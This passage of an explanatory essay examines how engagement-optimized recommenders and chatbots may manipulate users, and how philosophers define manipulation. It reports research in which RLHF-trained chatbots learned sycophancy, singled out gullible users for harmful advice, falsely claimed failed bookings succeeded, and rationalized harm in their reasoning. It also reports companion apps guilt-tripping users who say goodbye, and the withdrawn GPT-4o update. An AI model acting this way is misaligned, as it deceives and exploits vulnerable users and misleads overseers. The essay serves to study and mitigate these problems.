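So some deployed systems have an incentive to change users' tastes, at least in theory. The small gains at Kuaishou and Pinterest don't suggest dramatic manipulation, but, as with the bedtime reminders, a rise in use doesn't show what caused it. Finding out whether a system matched people's tastes or changed them would require evidence from outside the engagement logs, such as audits that compare feeds with what users say they want.

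### Taking the incentive away

Everitt and colleagues suggest breaking the path in the diagram by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original tastes, rather than for actual clicks. In the cooking example, the second conspiracy video would count as 0.3 clicks even if the viewer's real click rate had risen to 80%. The conspiracy route would score 0.6 and the cooking route 1.0, so shifting her tastes would no longer increase the recommender's reward. The model must predict how she would respond to each post without the influence of earlier posts.

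Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics through her own experience, a recommender that relies on her old tastes will keep showing her very little of it.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) offer a more general method that partly answers this. They call something delicate if it is hard to say what would be good for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective counts every effect of an action on the score except those that run through the delicate part. Designers calculate it by estimating how the user's preferences would have developed under some default, such as a policy they trust, and scoring each action as if the preferences had developed that way.

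They illustrate this with a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way, because its objective treats the person as still being on the path even after the agent pushes him. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. Similarly, a recommender with such an objective could respond to a user's new interest without gaining anything by creating it.

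A penalty like Carroll and colleagues' gives the system a reason to keep people close to the safe standard, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no reason either to change them or to hold them back. The difference matters if a user is changing her mind because of a good argument, since the penalty could lead the system to discourage that change.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three versions of their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. Preferences drifted less, accuracy was similar and training took less than 15% longer. The greater difficulty is that, for effects over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't separate the part caused by changes in preferences from the rest, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions about how people change.

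Some drift also remained, and even completely random recommendations caused some, because users on the simulated site become more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues accept that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its ordinary behaviour does no harm. They give the example of a user who is most interested in content that would radicalize her. A recommender would still show it to her, even without an incentive to radicalize her.

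## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A recommender picks from videos other people made, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training can change what it says to each user. Companies have trained some chatbots on whether people like a reply or keep talking after it. Like the simulated recommenders, a chatbot trained this way can raise its score by serving people well or by learning what gets them to like a reply or keep talking.

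### Turning approval into an objective

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text (pre-training), then to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Many developers add a third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and training shifts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers have usually paid trained raters to judge the answers, but users' own reactions are free and come from the people the company wants to please.

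*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a simple system at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. The researchers trained a reward model on old conversations to predict whether the user would reply again. The chatbot then drafted several answers, four in some tests, and sent the one with the highest score. In live A/B tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%.

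Meta tried a different signal, the heart that users can leave on a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a model for the Meta AI chatbot. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in all three, and the predicted chance of a heart at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the version with a heart weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. Scores for helpfulness and safety both fell when hearts were included, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight, although the researchers describe both as maintained.

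When training put too much weight on hearts, the model also began to end its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart to end a conversation warmly, so an affectionate farewell is a good way to get one. Chai's objective has the opposite effect because it counts a reply as engaging if the user answers it. The last reply before the user leaves therefore counts as a failure, however kind or useful it was.

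### Why approval and benefit come apart

A modest bias in people's ratings can become a large one in the model. In an invented example, users give a thumbs-up to 50% of honest comments on their business plans and 60% of flattering ones, and the model flatters 20% of the time before RLHF. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where *r* is the expected reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The model would flatter 65% of the time with *β* at 0.05, and 97% of the time with *β* at 0.02.

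Researchers use the term sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users, even at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains in general terms how flaws in human feedback can lead training to favour agreement over accuracy. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues note that people rate an answer before its consequences appear and often can't see everything the chatbot did.

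Users' early ratings of a chatbot can mislead. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions seek a relationship with the user and others avoid one. People rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. These versions also left people sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. The four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

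The question a company asks users also affects what the model learns. People did not rate the relationship-seeking versions as significantly more helpful at any stage, so training on "Was this helpful?" would have done much less to encourage friend-like behavior than training on "Was this engaging?"

### A simulated chatbot that singled out susceptible users

Williams and colleagues wanted to see what a model would learn if some users rewarded harmful answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round it held thousands of conversations, received simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and trained on the best- and worst-rated examples. Language models played all the users. The researchers built four settings:

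| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a harmful act, such as trying smoking | A conversation after which they went ahead and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
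| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The original model rarely behaved badly in most of these settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people would presumably disapprove of a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only a small share of "gameable" users, who would approve of such answers. The gameable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

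A hypothetical example shows why this increases approval. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of good advice 80% of the time and harmful advice 10% of the time, while the other two approve of good advice 20% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time.

- Good advice for everyone earns 78.8% approval.
- Harmful advice for everyone earns 11.6%.
- Harmful advice for the two gameable users and good advice for the rest earns 80.2%.

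A company watching average approval would see a rise of 1.4 points and might take it for a small improvement in quality.

The model learned to target and exploit users, but those users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so, or how clearly they would stand out. The model singled out gameable users even when their descriptions didn't call them gullible. The simulated recommenders had to plan far ahead to change people's tastes, but this model didn't, because conversations lasted one or two exchanges and it used weaknesses that the users already had.

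Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback, including Chai. This may be a coincidence, since companion apps also attract lonely and distressed people.

### Why filtering and safety training fell short

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. The added examples did improve the model's results on standard tests, but those tests were already poor at catching the problem. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored no worse than the original for sycophancy or toxicity, because the tests didn't include the kind of user it had learned to treat differently.

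Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, including one that rated harm on a five-point scale and one that turned rejected conversations into examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, filtering removed most of the blatant cases, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

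In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. It learned instead to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This tactic is harder for a filter to catch, because a good travel agent might ask the same thing.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but a company that relied on it to detect bad intentions would mostly have read that the advice was meant to help the user.

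### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and the company changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

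The GPT-4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

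OpenAI's tests failed for different reasons. Results from its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but users in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted the users over the experts. The A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence used in training. If people approve of flattery, a test based on approval will count it as an improvement.

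It is unknown how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a comparison with a version trained without those ratings. User choices may also have shaped GPT-4o more broadly. In a passage quoted by the blogger ziyunli, the Wall Street Journal's December 2025 article *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* reported that the model had learned from side-by-side choices that ChatGPT offered users millions of times a day. Staff called the approach "local user preference optimization".

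*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation of sycophancy, which blames users' preferences. It tracks sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose training is fully public, and finds that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. It also argues that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers' decisions. The findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, because user ratings can worsen sycophancy that a model already has. Public training pipelines also presumably lack anything like live ratings from ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time.

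The harm is harder to measure than the flattery. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are reason for serious concern, but without a comparison group it's impossible to tell from them how many crises the chatbot caused.

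### Guilt and curiosity at the moment of leaving

Some companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an artificial character, reply to a user's goodbye with messages that try to keep the person talking. Like Uber's message about being $10 short of $330, these replies are timed to the moment of leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a goodbye and two of them classified the app's reply.

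Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one tactic that the researchers considered manipulative. The share was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. About a third of the replies they counted as manipulative implied that the user was leaving too soon, which some people would call friendly. Others claimed that leaving would hurt the character, or described the character grabbing the user's arm.

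To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built, send a goodbye, and receive one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
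| Curiosity: there is "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure: complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neglect: "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The curiosity hook kept people longest, although they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got a plain farewell. It also didn't make readers significantly more likely to say they would quit. Customers may therefore penalize an app for clingy messages but not for the most effective tactic. In the audit, the five apps answered about 6% of goodbyes with a curiosity hook.

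Users sometimes kept sending messages without being more interested in the conversation. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the user repeated that she was leaving. Many people were being polite, and some were annoyed. The experiment had told participants to say goodbye, so they may not have needed to leave. Someone who needs to sleep might ignore the manipulative reply, or might stay longer than the 82 extra seconds measured here.

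Nobody outside the companies appears to know whether these replies were learned or written. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether they came from training for engagement, developers' instructions or a side effect of fine-tuning. Chai's 2023 objective would have rewarded them, since it favored replies that users answered. But Chai had the lowest share of these replies among the five, and it may have changed its system before the audit. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and the author of a possessive character may have wanted it that way. Sending the same goodbyes to a model before and after engagement training, with the same character description, would show what the training added.

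### Measuring and limiting the hooks

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) gives a language model a checklist for finding engagement hooks in a chatbot's replies. The list covers cliffhangers, unfinished topics that give the user a reason to return, attempts to make the user feel guilty for being away, claims to be always available, and invitations to come back that aren't tied to a task. Such a test is cheap enough to run before every release, but it checks wording and doesn't measure whether a phrase kept anyone talking.

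*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. Romance may prolong conversations, or people who are already absorbed may turn romantic. Either way, a reward model trained to predict long conversations could learn to favour romantic replies.

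Attempts to prevent sycophancy have run into trade-offs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes choosing the policy closest to the usual RLHF result among those no more sycophantic than the model was before RLHF. If *Don't Blame The Preferences* is right, this would leave most of the problem in place, because the model is already sycophantic before RLHF. But *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can also make it worse at changing its answer when a user has a good point.

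Another approach is to warn the user. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate program that monitors a conversation and alerts the user to manipulative replies. In an experiment with 150 people, participants without the program followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. Neither making people type a response to each warning nor briefing them in advance added a clear benefit. Participants rarely flagged manipulation themselves, even in the group that the warnings helped.

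Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, reports that most US state bills on chatbot safety focus on disclosure, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, objects that nearly all users already know this and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond.

### What developers say they optimize

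Chai's researchers openly described engagement as their goal, whereas OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. The company added reminders to take a break during long sessions, and said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. After the GPT-4o episode, it also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

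OpenAI still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return rate is a better measure than time spent because it doesn't penalize a chatbot for solving a problem quickly. But in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the relationship-seeking versions made people more inclined to seek AI companionship without making them measurably better off. A chatbot could raise its return rate in the same way.

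Commercial pressure may also work in the opposite direction. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called in a December 2025 memo for "better use of user signals" as competition from Google grew. Futurism takes this to mean increasing engagement, even if that leads to sycophancy. The phrase could equally refer to signals of lasting usefulness. Which reading is right depends on which signals OpenAI chose and how much weight it gave them.

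## When influence on choices counts as manipulation

People usually call an influence manipulative to criticise it, and critics have used the word for several of the systems described so far. Philosophers broadly agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion, which gives someone reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option, but they disagree about how to define it. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), separates two questions: which influences are manipulative, and what makes them wrong when they are wrong.

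Most philosophers separate the question of whether an influence is manipulative from the question of whether it is wrong, because manipulation can be justified. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to find a hidden bomb is manipulating her, but few people would want him to stop. Critics who accuse a platform of manipulation mean that it steers people wrongfully, so they need to answer both questions.

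### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally affects someone's decision in a way that she doesn't notice or understand. He usually exploits a weakness in how she decides, such as a bias or a passing mood, and the practice is more worrying the more closely he targets her. Manipulation has to be hidden, but it doesn't have to exploit a weakness or be targeted.

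They illustrate this with two stories about a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, her friends parade fine martinis in front of her until she gives in. She knows what they are doing, so the choice is still hers. In the other, different friends want her to stay sober. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Only the second group manipulated her, even though she made the better decision. This explains why people who discover such a plan can feel like puppets even if it did them no harm.

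Guilt trips are the hardest counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she cancels the trip. She may know exactly what he is doing, yet it still seems manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that if she can't resist such open pressure, it is coercion, and if she can, she has simply acted on bad reasons. This saves their definition only by denying that an obvious guilt trip is manipulation.

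Klenk also objects that if manipulation must be hidden, then whether it occurs depends on whether the victim notices. On that view, a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride hasn't manipulated him if the buyer sees through it. Regulators might then conclude that they should educate buyers instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues partly answer this objection by proposing to judge practices instead of individual attempts. They count a practice as manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation, even if it sometimes fails.

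### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares manipulation to adjusting a person's three "psychological levers": belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

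This covers the open guilt trip, provided the father is trying to make his daughter feel guiltier than he thinks she should. It also explains why a technique used to manipulate can also be harmless. Describing a famine vividly may make the listener only as concerned as the famine warrants, and a psychologist can use conditioning to help a patient want what she already thinks she should want.

One of Noggle's examples resembles the laboratory game in which an algorithm timed the rewards. According to a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, his students conspired to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door. In the story, he was soon lecturing from the hallway, because the students had given him a desire he had no reason to have.

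Noggle measures the ideal by the influencer's own beliefs, as with lying. A liar says what he believes to be false, and a manipulator leads someone away from what he himself considers ideal. Noggle accepts that an advertiser who sincerely believes what his advertisements suggest isn't a manipulator, even if he spreads the belief with imagery instead of argument. He compares the advertiser to someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat, who isn't a liar. But by this standard, executives who honestly think that more time in their app is good for everyone could use almost any trick to increase it without counting as manipulators. Other philosophers measure the ideal objectively, which avoids this problem, but then someone has to decide what the ideal is, such as how much guilt a person should feel about missing a Spanish lesson.

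Nagging is also hard to fit into the view that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, because a teenager who pesters his parents for a phone doesn't seem to give them a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. In 2025 Noggle proposed that such pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Whether all manipulative pressure works this way is still disputed.

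### Too little reflection

Cass Sunstein, who helped to popularise nudges, proposed another definition in 2016. As quoted by Susser and colleagues, it says that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition fits framing effects well. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. A surgeon who picks the first wording to get a yes relies on that reaction rather than on the patient's judgement.

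The difficulty with Sunstein's definition is the word "sufficiently". Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression without giving any reasons, yet few people would call that manipulation. Susser and colleagues add that how much reflection is sufficient depends on one's values. Sunstein thinks that manipulating a kidnapper could be justified. But if it is justified to give the kidnapper so little chance to reflect, that amount of reflection seems sufficient, and by Sunstein's definition the kidnapper hasn't been manipulated.

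Sunstein's 2025 book *Manipulation* begins with eight test cases. In one, to maximize engagement, a platform's AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on, and some users, including many teenagers, seem to become addicted. In another, a hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night without mentioning $90 in fees. Sunstein doubts that any single definition can cover everything and offers two. He defines manipulation before judging it, because a manipulative act might be good, as when a doctor manipulates a patient to protect her health. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

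### Indifference to reasons

For Klenk, a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons she has for doing so. He need not hide anything or wish her harm. He chooses the method because it works, and would have chosen it even if it had shown her no reasons. Klenk first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggests laziness and manipulators often plan with great care.

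He applies the idea to push notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. The notifications aren't manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users a reason to meditate, but they are if the designers wanted more engagement and would have used them whether or not they showed users a reason to meditate.

This definition describes optimizers better than the others do. In the invented exercise app, the bandit sends the guilt-inducing reminder because more people open it, regardless of whether it shows them a reason to exercise. But the definition also covers much ordinary selling, and parents who coax small children. Klenk accepts this and suspects that manipulation is often permissible, though he leaves that question open. If so, we can't conclude that a message is objectionable just because it is manipulative.

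### Whether a manipulator needs a purpose

Most of these definitions assume a manipulator who wants something. The exercise app's bandit only counts how often each message is sent and opened, yet it can settle on a message that we would call manipulative if a copywriter had picked it. There are three main ways to deal with this.

**The intent may lie with the company.** The company may not have intended the guilt, but it did intend to get more opens. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting people to do what one wants and recklessness about the means. A company that sets an algorithm to raise a score and never checks how it does so arguably meets that description. This is harder to apply to the bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform, because the company told people to go to sleep and could hardly have predicted that they would stay up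 later. In such a case, the company's responsibility depends mostly on what it does after it sees the results.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation along four dimensions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its score, and it counts as intending the influence if it acts as though it were pursuing it. One way to check for this intent is to use Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison, retraining the system in a simulation where it can't have that influence and seeing whether its policy changes.

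The profit-seeking trustee in the laboratory trust game seems to meet all four conditions. It gained by winning the investor's trust, it acted to win that trust, the investor couldn't see the plan, and the investor ended up worse off. The exercise app's bandit meets fewer of them. It has an incentive to get the user to open a reminder, but none to leave the user anxious afterwards, so any lasting anxiety is a side effect.

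This approach lets researchers test for intent without assuming that the system has a mind. Because it doesn't make that assumption, it also doesn't establish who is to blame.

One approach drops the requirement that manipulation be intentional. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a blog post by Klenk, focuses on non-accidental influence. If a bandit algorithm keeps sending a reminder because it works, its influence seems non-accidental even if nobody meant the reminder to cause guilt. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, from the same series, warns that generative AI increases the risk of unwitting manipulation by people with no malign intentions.

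*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes how this can happen in recommenders. Fast, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so a system that learns from clicks comes to favour content that triggers such reactions. Lerman calls the resulting mismatch with what people value "functional, not intended".

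Susser and colleagues defend the intent requirement by arguing that people expect accidents and circumstances to influence them in ways they don't notice, but don't expect someone to meddle secretly in their decisions. As a compromise, some philosophers say that machines exert "manipulation-like" influence, or that they manipulate only in a looser sense.

Klenk goes further and doubts that machines can aim to reveal reasons, since most can't even understand causes. This doubt is less convincing now that chatbots write out detailed arguments. But a chatbot trained on users' approval gets the same reward for a bad argument as for a good one if users like them equally.

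Which approach to use depends on the question. An investigator who wants to know what a policy is doing should look at the system's incentives, while a court deciding who should pay for the harm needs to look at the company. Neither has to settle whether an algorithm can have a purpose of its own.

### The case for optimization

A company can't justify every influence on its users' choices by pointing out that an interface has to present options in some order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. Jones bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, and the fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him. Likewise, a feed has to start with some video, but it doesn't have to start with the one most likely to keep a tired viewer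 awake.

Prices are easier to defend because they convey information. A driver learns from a surge fare that people are waiting. Susser and colleagues class open incentives as persuasion. In their example, a car dealership manager offers overtime pay to staff who work late, and the staff can decide that the pay isn't worth it. However, a price conveys less to someone who has nothing to compare it with, such as a driver who gets a private offer under dynamic pay.

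People may also welcome steering towards their own goals, as the volunteers who used HeartSteps to walk more presumably did. The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people to make their own choices, and that they value some forms of it, such as those in courtship. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend manipulates her to stop her from going back. Most people would probably approve, though they might wish the friend had found another way.

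This is a good defence of a reminder that someone asked for, but it doesn't cover everything a company might learn to do with that permission. A learner who asks an app to nag her about Spanish hasn't necessarily agreed to whichever kind of nagging scores best in tests on millions of people.

### Hypernudges, and whether they work

In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung argued that data and constant adjustment make digital nudges a different kind of influence, which she called "hypernudging". Susser and colleagues develop the idea. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level does so for everyone, whereas a platform can arrange the options for each customer and change them after seeing what she chooses. It also draws on patterns among many other people, which may reveal weaknesses she doesn't know she has.

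Susser and colleagues' clearest example is a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, the document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt vulnerable. A teenager who saw such an advertisement would have had little chance of knowing why it appeared just then. Facebook denied that it offered tools to target people by their emotional state.

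Sceptics reply that critics exaggerate these powers, as they have with older advertising. In 1997 Michael Phillips reviewed a large body of evidence and concluded that critics of advertising vastly overestimate its influence on consumers. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used Facebook data to target American voters in 2016, but Susser and colleagues concede that nobody knows how well its methods worked. Klenk and Hancock (*Autonomy and online manipulation*, 2019) add that someone can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous. They argue that anyone who claims online manipulation reduces people's autonomy must provide evidence.

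The field results are closer to the sceptics' view. Duolingo's bandit and the newer notification systems raised overall use by less than 1%. The laboratory algorithms had a much larger effect, but in a game with only a few cents at stake.

However, the average effect can be small even when the effect on a few people is large. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot, for example, gave harmful advice only to a small minority of users. A tiny average effect could occur because hypernudges hardly work at all, or because the danger of personalisation lies in finding the few people on whom a trick works. To tell which is true, a company would have to look for large effects among the users most likely to be susceptible.

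### How the accounts classify the cases

The table shows how each account would probably classify eight of the cases if a person had chosen the influence deliberately for its effect on behaviour. The second-column verdicts on the surge map and the $330 message come from Susser and colleagues. The other entries are based on applying the definitions to the facts given earlier.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty belief, desire or emotion | Too little reflection | Indifference to reasons |
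|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's surge map | Only if it mixes forecasts with current demand | Only if it misleads | No | No |
| Dynamic pay | Yes, if offers secretly depend on a driver's past behaviour | Only if it misleads drivers about normal pay | The countdown, yes | The countdown, probably |
| Trip bonus | No | No | No | No |
| Uber's $330 message | No | Yes, if it inflates an arbitrary goal | Partly | Yes |
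| Duolingo's practice reminder | No | Only if the guilt or worry is excessive | Partly | Yes |
| Sleep reminder | The clip, no; the later feed, yes | The clip, no; the feed, if people stayed up against their better judgement | The clip, no; the feed, probably | The clip, no; the feed, yes |
| Laboratory reward schedule | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Companion app's farewell message | Mostly no | Yes, if it causes undue guilt | Yes | Yes |

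The $330 message produces the sharpest disagreement. Susser and colleagues accept that it exploits drivers' attachment to goals, but they don't consider it manipulative because it is neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly timed such goals to coincide with a driver's bills. A learning system could arrive at similar timing without data on bills, by finding the evenings when the driver is most likely to keep working. Noggle would consider the message manipulative if its writers thought that reaching $330 didn't matter, while for Klenk it is enough that they chose it because it kept drivers on the road.

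The laboratory schedule does not fit Sunstein's 2016 definition well. A player may think hard about which side pays better, but the algorithm has arranged for her to see misleading evidence, so it exploits her reasoning instead of bypassing it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo thinks this is typical of manipulation. In his view, a manipulated person's ability to respond to reasons is turned against her.

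One of the most serious complaints about dynamic pay is that it might pay the neediest drivers the least. None of the accounts of manipulation covers this complaint, because a low offer made openly may be unfair but doesn't trick anyone. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about Uber's practice of offering drivers the next trip before the current one ends. They don't think it is obviously manipulative, but they say there may be other reasons to question it.

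Some philosophers conclude that the definition of manipulation matters less than it seems. Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. Barnhill suggests finding the feature that leads people to call an influence manipulative, then asking whether that feature is objectionable.

### Disclosure, endorsement and whose goal it serves

Three questions pick out the features that the accounts disagree about, and anyone can ask them without first choosing a definition.

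**Would the influence still work if the company disclosed it?** A trip bonus would, because it works only if drivers know about it. The laboratory schedule would probably work much less well if players knew that an algorithm was placing one side's rewards where they were unlikely to look. How much should a company have to disclose? Sunstein asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues think not, because people can already tell that the warnings are meant to discourage smoking. It would be different if the alcohol lobby had paid officials for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers. By that reasoning, a platform should disclose what a message is for and how the system chose it.

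An influence that depends on secrecy is suspect, but influence can also be harmful when people know about it. Guilt trips, for example, can work even on someone who recognizes them. Klenk imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who isn't planning to have children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision.

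**Would the person endorse it afterwards?** This question can catch open pressure. Someone who stayed up because a companion app begged her not to leave may wish the next morning that it hadn't. Lerman recommends asking people for their considered preferences, since behavioural data record only what they did. But if a system has changed what someone wants, she may approve because of that change. It helps to compare her answer with what she wanted beforehand, or with the answers of similar people in a holdout group. The question should also cover both the outcome and the method. The woman whose friends posted the articles about alcohol might be glad she stayed sober and still resent what they did.

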